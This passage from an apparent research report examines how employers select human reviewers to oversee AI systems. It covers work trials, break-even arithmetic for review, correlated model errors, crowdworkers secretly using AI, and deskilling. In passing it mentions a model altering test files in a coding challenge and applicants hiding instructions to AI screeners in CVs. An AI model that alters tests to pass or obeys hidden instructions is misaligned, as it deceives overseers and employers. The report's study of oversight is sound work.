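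Reviewers can build a record faster. Someone who checks 20 outputs a day, of which 2% are flawed, will encounter about 100 flaws in a working year. But the record is complete only if somebody later finds out which of the accepted outputs were flawed. If colleagues recheck only the rejected outputs, they will see the false alarms but not the misses. A policy official makes too few large decisions to build a record this way, but could forecast smaller things, such as how many incidents hospitals will report in the first year of a new rule.

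Years of experience are a poor substitute for a scored record, with a predictive validity of only 0.07 in the table above.

AI has made recent records harder to interpret. In Ming's pilot study, models alone forecast much better than people without AI, so a person who quietly copied a model could have built a better record than most people who did their own thinking. Gan and Gan argue that a single score achieved with assistance can't show whether the person is also building the skill to work without it. A record from before strong AI is better evidence of a person's own judgment, but their skill may have declined since, and younger applicants have no such record.

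The most informative part of a recent record is the cases where the person disagreed with the AI. When a reviewer followed the model's advice and was right, it is hard to tell whether they would have reached the same answer alone. Overriding the model 40 times and being right 30 times is some evidence of independent judgment, though the reviewer might have consulted a second model. Employers should ask for every override, because applicants could otherwise submit only the ones that make them look good.

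### Cost, access and AI use

Work trials take too much time to use as a first screen. Giving 1,000 applicants a two-day trial would take 2,000 days of their time, and staff would have to supervise and mark every trial. The cost is more reasonable for finalists. METR's advert offers salaries from $250,000, or about $1,000 per working day. If METR paid trial candidates at that rate, two days for each of four finalists would cost about $8,000, plus travel and staff time. By comparison, METR has offered $21,000 just for a referral, according to its *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist*. A planted-error test takes a lot of work to build but little to score, though the employer has to keep replacing errors as applicants share them.

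Trials also favour people who can take time away from work and family. Hoover (2026), in *Out*, describes a designer who took days off and flew to San Francisco for a trial over a long weekend. The designer enjoyed it and got the job, but someone with small children or an inflexible employer might have had to decline. According to Shibu (2026), in *This Startup CEO Conducts Job Interviews on Sundays*, the legal start-up Crosby holds trials lasting several hours on Sundays, and candidates were relieved not to have to use vacation days. That helps people with weekday jobs, but not those who care for family at weekends. Paying applicants and keeping the trial short, as METR does, makes trials practical for more people.

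People the organization already knows may also have an advantage. Referral bonuses bring in the contacts of people who hear about them, and applicants whose previous jobs produced public results can more easily show a good track record. An employer can reduce these advantages by giving every plausible applicant the same short work test and marking it without names. Trials are harder to make anonymous, because the assessors meet the applicants and may start to judge whether they like them.

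Candidates can use AI in a remote trial, as in any unsupervised test, and two days give them plenty of time to polish a model's answer. METR's careers page gives no rule on AI use in its take-home tests, but its usual trial is in person, where assessors can see how people work. An employer that wants to measure unaided judgment should also supervise planted-error tests, since a model may be able to find many of the errors.

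## Whether someone the model outscores can still oversee it

These selection methods all require applicants who can oversee a model that outscores them. If an overseer has to be better at the task than the model, then for many tasks nobody qualifies. If oversight takes a different skill, suitable people may be fairly common, but testing applicants on the task itself will often select the wrong ones.

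### The argument that an outscored person adds nothing

The argument against overseers whom the model outscores is that the model is right more often than they are, so it is probably right when they disagree. Overruling it will therefore do more harm than good, and an overseer who never does so adds nothing.

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases right, a person gets 70 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. The person will be right about 7 of the model's 10 errors and wrong about 27 of the 90 cases it got right. They will disagree on about 34 cases, and the person will be right in only about 7 of them. If the person's answer always overrides the model's, accuracy falls from 90% to 70%.

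But the person doesn't have to overrule the model every time they disagree. If they overrule it in 5 of the 7 cases where they are right, and in only 2 of the 27 where they are wrong, accuracy rises to 93%, even though they are still much worse at the task than the model. Their value as an overseer comes from knowing when to overrule the model, which their score of 70 doesn't measure.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, make the same point mathematically. Whether a person and an AI together outperform either alone depends on how well they correct each other's errors in each case, not just on their average accuracy. In seven clinical case studies, they also found what they call a "dominance trap". When the AI was much stronger than the people, they corrected it less, so the combination could fail to beat the AI even when it made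 errors they could have caught.

### What an outscored person may have to offer

People can often check work they couldn't have produced. Few programmers could match the best entries in Anthropic's public challenge, but anyone could have run the command that showed whether a model had altered the test files. Checking that a citation exists takes seconds. But employers can usually automate such simple checks, which leaves overseers with the errors that take real understanding to find. Finding a bad assumption in a long analysis may require as much knowledge as writing the analysis.

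A person may also have information the model lacks. For example, a nurse might know that a patient stopped taking a drug last week. Psychologists call these "broken leg" cases, after Paul Meehl's example of a formula that predicts someone will go to the cinema but doesn't account for the leg they have just broken.

Some of this advantage is temporary. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people chatting with a model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. The original researchers thought participants had succeeded partly by cross-examining the model. But on factual questions, participants who had longer conversations were less likely to be right. *Confirmation bias* suggests a simpler explanation: people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy helps less as models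 learn more facts. Knowledge of a particular patient or office should stay useful for longer, at least until the employer gives the model access to the same records.

Some decisions have no correct answer, so a model can't be more accurate than a person at making them. Gaube and colleagues include judgments about justice and fairness in the overseer's job. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the AI Act gives no specific guidance on how much unequal treatment by an AI system is unacceptable, so the people who build and use the system have to decide. Even if a bank's model predicts defaults better than any loan officer, the bank still has to decide how large a gap in approval rates between ethnic groups to tolerate. It may also want a person to answer for each decision. These are good reasons to keep people in charge of such choices, but not to let them overrule the model's predictions of who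 will default.

Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to be effective. The overseer can take over when the AI fails or reaches its limits, detect its errors, or work with it so well that together they outperform either alone. Someone the model outscores can still be valuable in the first way, because a doctor who is right 70% of the time is much better than a system that has stopped working. For that purpose, the employer should care about unaided skill, which a supervised test without AI measures.

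### When review makes the output better

Whether a reviewer improves a model's accuracy depends on three rates. Let *e* be the share of the model's outputs that are wrong, *h* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and *f* the share of sound outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Then

accuracy after review = (1 − *e*) + *e* × *h* − (1 − *e*) × *f*.

The first term is the model's own accuracy, so review helps if

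*e* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of errors (*h*) and overturns 2% of sound outputs (*f*). If the model is wrong 5% of the time, then in 1,000 outputs the reviewer corrects 30 of the 50 errors and overturns 19 of the 950 sound outputs, so accuracy rises by 1.1 percentage points. If a better model is wrong only 1% of the time, the same reviewer corrects 6 of the 10 errors but overturns about 20 of the 990 sound outputs, and accuracy falls by about 1.4 points. The reviewer breaks even when the model's error rate is *f* / (*h* + *f*), or about 3.2%.

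Even a reviewer who caught all 10 errors would do net harm by spoiling 20 sound outputs. At a 1% error rate, someone who corrects 60% of errors has to overturn fewer than one sound output in 165 to do more good than harm. Wrongly overturning good work therefore matters more as models improve. An employer has to test for it when choosing reviewers, because a test that only counts the errors people find could select reviewers who make a good model's outputs worse.

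The employer could instead tell its reviewers to overturn an output only when they are very sure. This can prevent a reviewer from doing harm, but the review will help little unless the reviewer is good at telling errors from sound work. In the bell-curve model from the first section, the reviewer in the example has a sensitivity (d′) of 2.3. With the best threshold for a 1% error rate, this reviewer would almost never overturn sound work but would catch only about 20% of the errors, which would raise accuracy by 0.12 percentage points. With a d′ of 1, even the best threshold would raise accuracy by practically nothing.

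The condition counts both kinds of mistake equally. If a missed error does more than 3.3 times as much harm as a spoiled output, the original reviewer is still worth having at a 1% error rate. That is plausible for a missed bleed in a brain scan but much less so for a missed error in a typical product description.

Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors as the model improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare targets, and cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the AI's accuracy. If the reviewer in the example caught only 40% of errors at a 5% error rate, they would correct 20 outputs and spoil 19, leaving almost no net benefit.

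### How people and AI perform together

The best-known evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which analyzed 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

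The result depended heavily on which was better alone. When people were, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One group of researchers used the same set-up for several tasks, two of which illustrate the difference:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
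| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves over the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is close to what a reviewer does.

Their newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers generative AI. AI agents found and read the studies, producing 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. The two analyses share almost no studies, so the finding doesn't depend on one set of experiments or on older technology. However, the researchers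 checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so they may have missed errors the agents made.

These results seriously challenge the assumption that adding a person makes an AI system safer. But they are averages for whoever took part, often online workers, so they are weak evidence about people an employer has chosen for their ability to catch errors. Most of the experiments also combined people and AI in the same way. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, though the researchers caution that another feature of those experiments could explain this.

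Studies of medical diagnosis show that the way people and AI models work together might matter a lot. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. Access barely helped, even though the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. But Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on a study of over 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than either kind alone. People and models made systematically different errors, which cancelled out when the researchers combined their diagnoses.

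An outscored doctor may therefore have useful information that gets lost when the doctor only consults or reviews the AI. An employer can preserve some of it by recording the doctor's judgment before showing them the model's.

### Whether ability and expertise predict who catches errors

If general reasoning ability made people good at catching a model's errors, employers could keep using reasoning tests to select overseers, provided they supervised the tests. Recchia and colleagues tested whether it does, using 192 people with no special training in the subjects they were asked about. Each person answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. They answered first alone and then after questioning an older OpenAI model, which they knew was usually but not always right. For every participant, the model was wrong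 about exactly one of the four questions.

People alone got 55% right, the model 75%, and people with the model 71%. People with the model reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases (about 38%) where the model had been wrong. In 20 of those 72 cases the model had simply changed its answer, but in 40 the participants had noticed it contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it from several angles. They also went wrong on about 18% of the questions the model had got right. The model was right three times as often as it was wrong, so these errors outnumbered the corrections and, by the condition for review, made the results worse than the model's alone.

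Afterwards the participants took four short reasoning tests. Their accuracy on the main task correlated with numeracy at 0.25 and with logical deduction at 0.15, and had no clear relation to the other two tests. In more detailed analyses, neither numeracy nor deduction was a significant predictor. This suggests reasoning tests only weakly predict who will oversee a model well. But a score based on four questions is mostly luck, which makes every correlation look smaller than it is, so there may still be a useful relationship.

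Knowledge of the subject seems to matter more. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were all correct for the first 10 images and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
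|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A test that used only correct suggestions would have shown almost no difference between the groups. With wrong suggestions, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced. They were still wrong more than half the time, so an employer can't assume that a senior person will resist bad advice.

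Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, observed something similar in a task much closer to evaluating AI systems. They gave 20 professionals, from designers to data scientists, a take-home task that a large US software company had used in hiring. Participants had 30 minutes to use an AI agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The instructions made clear that the data didn't record who had left. If participants didn't intervene, the agent made up a label from some of the variables and then predicted it from the same variables, so its accuracy of 90% or more was meaningless.

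Eleven of the 20 submissions contained this flaw. People with more data-science expertise more often broke the problem into parts and questioned the agent's assumptions, while novices more often handed over important decisions and had trouble judging the result. Participants who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to submit invalid work. Ma and colleagues present the study as a source of hypotheses because it is so small. Still, a grader who rewarded completeness would have favoured people who overlooked the central problem, which is a risk for employers that use such tasks.

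Some evidence also suggests that expertise matters most on hard questions. In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026), seniority and knowledge of the topic helped scientists only with the most difficult predictions, which concerned how factors combine. On these, experienced scientists did slightly better than the AI systems, though the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.084). If the pattern is real, an expert who scores lower than a model on average could still be the right person to review its hardest cases.

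### Evaluators who overruled GPT-4

The clearest field evidence on overruling a model comes from hiring. For *Finding Talent in the Age of AI*, Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2025) worked with a nonprofit in Ghana that recruits graduates to teach in poor rural schools. In 2023 its evaluators graded six essays from each applicant, and those with a high enough total score could attend a day of in-person assessment. GPT-4 graded the same essays using the nonprofit's criteria.

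The researchers randomly assigned 697 applications to three groups. In the first, the evaluators' grades decided who advanced. In the second, evaluators gave a grade, saw GPT-4's, and could then change their own. In the third, GPT-4's grades decided who advanced. Different people ran the assessment day, and they didn't know which group an applicant was in. The table shows the results after adjusting for differences between applicants.

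| Who decided | Passed the essay stage | Received an offer | Accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators alone | 59% | 21% | 15% |
| Evaluators who saw GPT-4's grades | 65% | 26% | 17% |
| GPT-4 alone | 89% | 38% | 26% |

The small improvements from showing evaluators GPT-4's grades were not statistically significant. When an evaluator's first grade differed from GPT-4's, the final grade still differed 81% of the time. Evaluators were especially reluctant to raise a grade. Their final grade still differed in 87% of the cases where GPT-4 had given the higher grade, compared with 45% where it had given the lower one.

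GPT-4's advantage came partly from leniency, because passing more applicants leads to more offers. But it also seems to have ranked applicants better. About 43% of the applicants it passed received offers, compared with 35% of those the evaluators passed without seeing its grades. Among roughly the top 30 applicants in each group, the figures were 57% for GPT-4, 31% for evaluators working alone, and 43% for evaluators who saw GPT-4's grades. It is unclear from the data whether the evaluators who saw the grades really did worse than GPT-4 alone.

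Part of the explanation is that many applicants had used AI to write their essays. Evaluators became more sceptical of such essays as they graded, though the criteria didn't require it, and followed GPT-4's grades less often for them. This may reflect a defensible view of what makes a good teacher, or the evaluators may have been overturning sound judgments for a reason unrelated to the outcome. The assessment day came about a month after applications closed, so they couldn't learn from it while grading. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* found that AI explanations were associated with better joint results when people also learned whether the AI had been right, and with worse results when they didn't.

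The experiment shows that experienced staff can be given advice that is better than their own judgment and still mostly reject it. It doesn't show that evaluators are useless, because it measured success by who impressed the nonprofit's own assessors, not by who taught well. The task was also so subjective that two evaluators gave an essay the same grade only 44% of the time.

### How often reviewers reject sound work

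Few studies report both how many errors reviewers catch and how much sound work they reject. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) reports both. The study tested people on the mistakes of four commercial face recognition algorithms, of a kind that is more accurate than people. Each of 801 untrained reviewers saw 12 pairs of photographs and judged whether each pair showed the same person. In nine pairs, an algorithm would have wrongly declared a match.

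The reviewers recognized about 91% of these false matches at the least strict of the three security settings and 79% at the strictest. This is strong evidence that people can catch the errors of a system that outperforms them. But stricter settings leave only false matches between people who look very alike, and the reviewers' sensitivity fell from 1.81 to 1.24. Sensitivity also varied between algorithms with similar accuracy, so someone who oversees one system well may be mediocre at overseeing another.

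They also judged that a third of the true matches showed different people. The test probably exaggerates this problem, because most pairs were of different people, the true matches were unusually hard, and the researchers counted "I am not sure" as "different".

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of planted errors and rejected 10% of the correct ratings.

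The explanation attached to an output can also affect how reviewers judge it. In the September 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, all the reviewers were language models. A detailed account of the supposed checking raised the overall share of correct recommendations they rejected from 39% to 60%. The model most prone to this was about 94% confident both when it was right and when it was wrong. The two frontier models changed little.

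People might respond differently to such explanations. Researchers who study people have worried more that explanations make them too trusting. Still, the study gives employers a reason to test applicants with the same display they will use at work, since changing the presentation can alter how much sound work a reviewer rejects.

The last column of the table applies the condition for review to these rates. It gives the error rate above which review would improve accuracy, assuming reviewers correct every error they catch.

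| Reviewers | Errors caught | Sound outputs rejected | Review helps if the AI is wrong more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer in the example | 60% | 2% | 3% |
| Experts checking video ratings (*EduPanel*) | 44% | 10% | 19% |
| Language models, no account of checking (Chen and colleagues) | 99% | 39% | 28% |
| Untrained people checking faces, strictest setting (Edakoth and colleagues) | 79% | 33% | 29% |
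| People questioning a chatbot (Recchia and colleagues) | 38% | 18% | 32% |
| Language models, detailed account (Chen and colleagues) | 100% | 60% | 38% |

Many systems that organizations use are wrong far less often than the ones in these tests. On the job, reviewers would probably reject sound work less often, but they might also catch fewer errors. None of the human reviewers in the tests had been selected for their ability to tell sound work from faulty work.

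An employer can reduce the damage by requiring two people to agree before anyone overturns an output. If the model is wrong 1% of the time and both people perform like the reviewer in the example but judge independently, they would correct 3.6 of the 10 errors in 1,000 outputs and turn 0.4 correct outputs into errors. Accuracy would rise by about 0.3 percentage points, whereas with one reviewer it would fall by 1.4. Real reviewers tend to make similar mistakes, so the benefit would be smaller. The AI Act's rule for remote biometric identification does the opposite by requiring two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. With reviewers like those at the strictest setting in the face study, about 4% of false matches would be confirmed, but 55% of true ones would be rejected. Losing that many true matches can be reasonable where a false match may lead to an arrest.

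A selection test can identify applicants who often reject sound outputs. Someone who wrongly rejects one in ten has less than a 2% chance of accepting 40 in a row. But when the model's error rate is 1%, an overseer's rate of wrong rejections needs to be below 0.6%. To be reasonably confident that an applicant meets that standard, the employer would have to see them judge about 500 sound outputs without a wrong rejection, which would take nearly 17 hours at two minutes each. For a very accurate model, the employer can therefore use the test to rule people out, but will have to measure the error rates of those it hires during probation, by rechecking a sample of the outputs they overturn.

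## What poor selection does to the quality of oversight

Poor selection harms the people an AI system affects only if the employer chooses someone with poor judgment, that person misses errors a better overseer would have caught, and nobody else catches them. None of the studies described so far tests this whole chain, which would require hiring overseers by different methods and counting the errors each group later let through. Research on hiring tests mostly follows candidates only as far as a score, an offer or a manager's rating, and research on oversight mostly studies whoever took part, regardless of how they were chosen. The airport study comes closest, because screeners who spotted more fictional threats also found more real items in covert tests, but the airport already employed them all. The evidence for some of the individual steps is better.

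### When two reviewers share a model

Suppose two reviewers check every output, either can stop it, and each misses 30% of the errors. If their misses are independent, 9% of the errors (0.3 × 0.3) get past both. If both ask the same model and accept its answer, they miss the same errors, and 30% get past, the same as with one reviewer.

Most pairs would fall somewhere between these extremes. If *m* is the share of errors each reviewer misses, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, then

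share of errors that get past both = *m*² + *ρ* × *m* × (1 − *m*).

With a correlation of 0.5, 19.5% of the errors get through, more than twice as many as with independent reviewers. Honest reviewers aren't fully independent either, since some errors are hard for everyone to catch.

Independence can matter more than individual skill. If two reviewers each miss 54% of errors, and their misses are independent, about 29% of errors get past both. That is slightly better than the pair who share a model, even though each independent reviewer is much worse alone. But independent reviewers also make separate false alarms, so together they reject more work that is sound.

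Someone who used AI to pass the hiring test seems likely to use it for reviewing too, because it has already worked for them and a person who couldn't pass alone may have little else to rely on. But this is an inference, and someone who passed honestly might also start using AI at work.

Using different models helps only to a limited extent, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so they would have agreed a third of the time if they had chosen among them at random. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. For two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average,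 the paper's regression implies agreement of about 74%. Models from the same company agreed only about 2 percentage points more often than otherwise similar models from different companies.

A reviewer's model can also make the same errors as the model under review. Suppose the model under review gets 100 questions wrong, and the reviewer's model gets half of those wrong too. If the two models give the same answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, they will match on 30 questions, and the reviewer will see no reason to object. Chance alone would produce about 17 matches. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

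The models tested were mostly older ones answering exam questions, and their errors in a long report may overlap less. Still, the pattern suggests that a second model becomes a less independent check as models improve.

### People paid for their own judgment

Clients have long paid crowdworkers, who do small online tasks, for answers that are supposed to come from people. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a dollar each to summarize medical abstracts (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Using a purpose-built detector and records of what workers typed and pasted, they estimated that AI had helped produce 33–46% of the summaries. They had only 46 summaries and deliberately chose a task that is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot.

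Later estimates of AI use vary widely by platform and task. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025. They suspected AI use in over 80% of the responses from Mechanical Turk but under 10% of those from Prolific, a rival platform. They relied largely on signs such as copying and pasting, and could not confirm who had used AI. In a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, 34% of Prolific participants said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions.

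*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiences of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Forty-four had noticed AI-written answers, as had 60% of those with more than five years' experience. More than half of the 100 had used crowdworkers to evaluate the output of AI models, which is a simple kind of oversight. Some of the evaluations they recorded as human may therefore have come from AI.

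Handing labelling work to a model doesn't necessarily make the labels worse. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowdworkers labelled texts from published social science studies. Models agreed with human coders about as much as the coders agreed with one another, while the crowdworkers agreed with the coders less. A crowdworker who secretly copied a model might therefore produce better labels on average. But the client would lose the chance of an answer that differs from the model's, which is the main reason to pay a person to check a model.

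Crowdworkers are anonymous, earn a small fee per task and have no career to protect, so their rates of AI use are weak evidence of how often hospital reviewers or government officials would use it. Overseers have more to lose, though targets that reward quick approvals would tempt them similarly. The studies do show that paying people for their own judgment doesn't guarantee that they supply it.

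An employer can check whether two reviewers tend to miss the same things by giving both the same 100 planted errors. If each misses 30 and their misses are independent, about 9 should be the same. An overlap of 25 would be a good reason to ask how they work, particularly if a popular model misses the same 25. The overlap wouldn't prove anything, because those errors might just be the hard ones.

### Selecting people who break the rules

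In the earlier example, 30 of 1,000 applicants used AI and took 30 of the 50 posts. If the employer had banned AI, it would have unintentionally selected for rule-breaking, because people who broke the ban would make up 3% of applicants but 60% of hires. If only ten people had cheated, they would still make up 1% of applicants but 20% of hires.

This is a particular problem in oversight because managers can't see much of the work. They can see that a reviewer approved an output, but not whether the reviewer read it. The organization also depends on overseers to report their own mistakes. Someone who understands the system and can stop it, but doesn't much care whether it does harm, lacks the fitting intentions that Sterz and colleagues require for effective oversight.

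The arithmetic shows only that the test favours people who broke one rule, not that they would also approve outputs unread. Hickman only conjectured that cheats may not make ideal employees, and the survey by Robie and colleagues compared AI use with predicted job fit, not with conduct at work. To test this directly, an employer would have to hire some people despite signs of cheating, hide those signs from their managers, and later compare how often these hires and their colleagues approved outputs without opening them.

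A serious case can also be made that using AI in an application is ordinary behaviour. Fortune (2025) reports the view that job seekers may see it as "leveling the playing field", since employers use AI to filter them. About 63% of US applicants have had an interview with an AI system, according to Axios (2026). Rules are often unclear or missing, and even people who worry about AI use may not question their own. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed researchers about AI contaminating human data, but did not tell them to avoid using AI in their answers. Nine of the 155 who completed the survey said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of it.

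Clear instructions might solve much of the problem if most AI users mean no harm. Xu and Malkin detected no AI use in a group of Prolific participants they had asked not to use it. But the group had only 50 people, and AI use on Prolific was low to begin with, so the result could be chance.

Unclear rules don't excuse every applicant who misuses AI. The hiring software company Greenhouse found that 65% of US hiring managers had caught applicants using AI deceptively, for example by reading from AI-written scripts, hiding instructions to AI screeners in a CV or appearing as a deepfake. Someone who hides instructions in a CV presumably knows that the employer wouldn't approve.

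Using AI is weak evidence of dishonesty if the employer never mentioned it, but an applicant who uses it despite a clear ban has chosen to break a rule. If a clear ban persuades 20 of the 30 AI users to work without it, the employer recovers most of the test's benefit. But the ten who ignore the ban still get a fifth of the posts, and their work will involve enforcing rules.

### Skill after hiring

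A hiring test measures people once, and even a well-chosen overseer may later get worse at the job. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to point out possible growths. The centres used the AI on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare how 19 very experienced doctors performed without it before and after its introduction.

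In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unaided examinations, or 28.4%. In the three months after, they did so in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

If a reviewer's ability to catch errors fell by the same proportion, about a fifth, someone who caught 60% when hired would soon catch only 47%. But there are several reasons not to take the figure at face value:

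- The doctors became much busier. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take patients from the waiting list. They performed nearly twice as many examinations in the second period, and the study has no data on how long the doctors spent looking.
- The centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest drops, which could partly be regression to the mean.
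- The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.
- Doctors who had the AI switched on during the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the earlier unaided rate. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it could mean that something other than lost skill lowered detection in those months.

Budzyń and colleagues interpret the last result differently, suspecting that AI exposure lowers doctors' unaided performance and that trials comparing examinations with and without AI have therefore overstated its benefits. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence that clinicians lose skills after using AI and found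 only Budzyń and colleagues' study.

A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they no longer had it. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

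| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before, but the trial can't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. Some of the inexperienced doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase.

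The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would fit the Polish team's guess that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, which is a change in attention more than a loss of ability.

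After the Polish centres introduced AI, nearly half of their examinations were still unaided, so if AI did cause the drop, regular practice without it wasn't enough to prevent it. An employer that wants to know how well its overseers work alone should test them during a period when they normally use AI, because a long break from it before the test could hide the problem.

AI can also help people learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, though the study covered only six doctors. All of this research also concerns people who search for growths with AI's help, and checking a model's finished work may weaken different skills.

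### Oversight in name only

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, has argued that requiring human oversight can give false assurance, a critique summarized by Sterz and colleagues. Green analysed 41 policy documents from around the world, many of which rely on human discretion to make automated decisions safe. But research suggests that people often accept a system's bad outputs and override its good ones. Oversight that doesn't work may then serve mainly to legitimize a flawed system. Green wants institutions to produce evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so.

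Poor selection makes false assurance more likely because organizations decide what to deploy partly by how much they trust the checks. Suppose a hospital considers a tool that makes 500 errors in 10,000 scans. It expects its reviewers to catch 60% of them, decides it can tolerate the remaining 200, and buys the tool. If the reviewers used AI to pass their hiring test and catch only 20%, 400 errors get through. The reviewers still seem useful because they catch 100 errors that would otherwise be missed. But the hospital might never have bought the tool without them, and if its old procedure made fewer than 400 errors, patients would have been better off.

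That example is hypothetical. To show that it happens, researchers would need to find organizations that deployed a system because they had overestimated their oversight.

The overseers can also suffer. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do so. When something goes wrong, the person who approved the output is easy to identify and blame. According to Sterz and colleagues, a person isn't morally responsible for an outcome if they knew too little about the situation. An honest applicant who did well on an irrelevant test may be in that position if the employer puts them in charge of a system they can't understand. Most of the blame should then go to the employer. Someone who cheated to get the job is harder to excuse, since they had reason to know they might not be able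 to do it.

Green's critique also implies a limit to what better selection can achieve. If a reviewer has 15 seconds per output, or no authority to reject one, hiring a more capable person mostly makes the oversight look more credible. Blaming a bad hire can even help the organization avoid fixing the lack of time or authority. But the critique doesn't show that selection is pointless. Sterz and colleagues also cite cases in which people caught automated systems' errors, and they consider the evidence mixed.

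### What suspicion costs

Employers can also go too far in trying to keep AI users out. In a Greenhouse survey, 89% of 500 respondents from the UK and Ireland believed they had turned away real candidates because their applications seemed fake or AI-generated (Kitson, 2026, *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications*). Nine in ten had changed their hiring process because of such applications, about half of them by adding another interview with a person. The full survey covered 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries (Employment Practices Solutions, 2026, *Is That Applicant Real?*).

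Like the survey figures on suspected cheating, the 89% is a share of employers, so it doesn't show how many applicants this happens to. Employers also rarely find out which rejections were mistakes. Greenhouse has a commercial interest too, since its chief executive recommends that employers interview every applicant with voice AI. But Axios reports a similar worry among recruiters, only 21% of whom were "very confident" that their systems weren't weeding out qualified people.

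Wrongful rejections harm applicants more than they harm the employer. Suppose the employer in the earlier example has 1,000 honest applicants and rejects 100 of them at random as suspected AI users. It then hires the best 50 of the remaining 900, whose expected performance is 0.81 standard deviations above average instead of 0.83. The employer would never notice the difference, but the 100 rejected applicants would lose their chance at the job because of a false suspicion.

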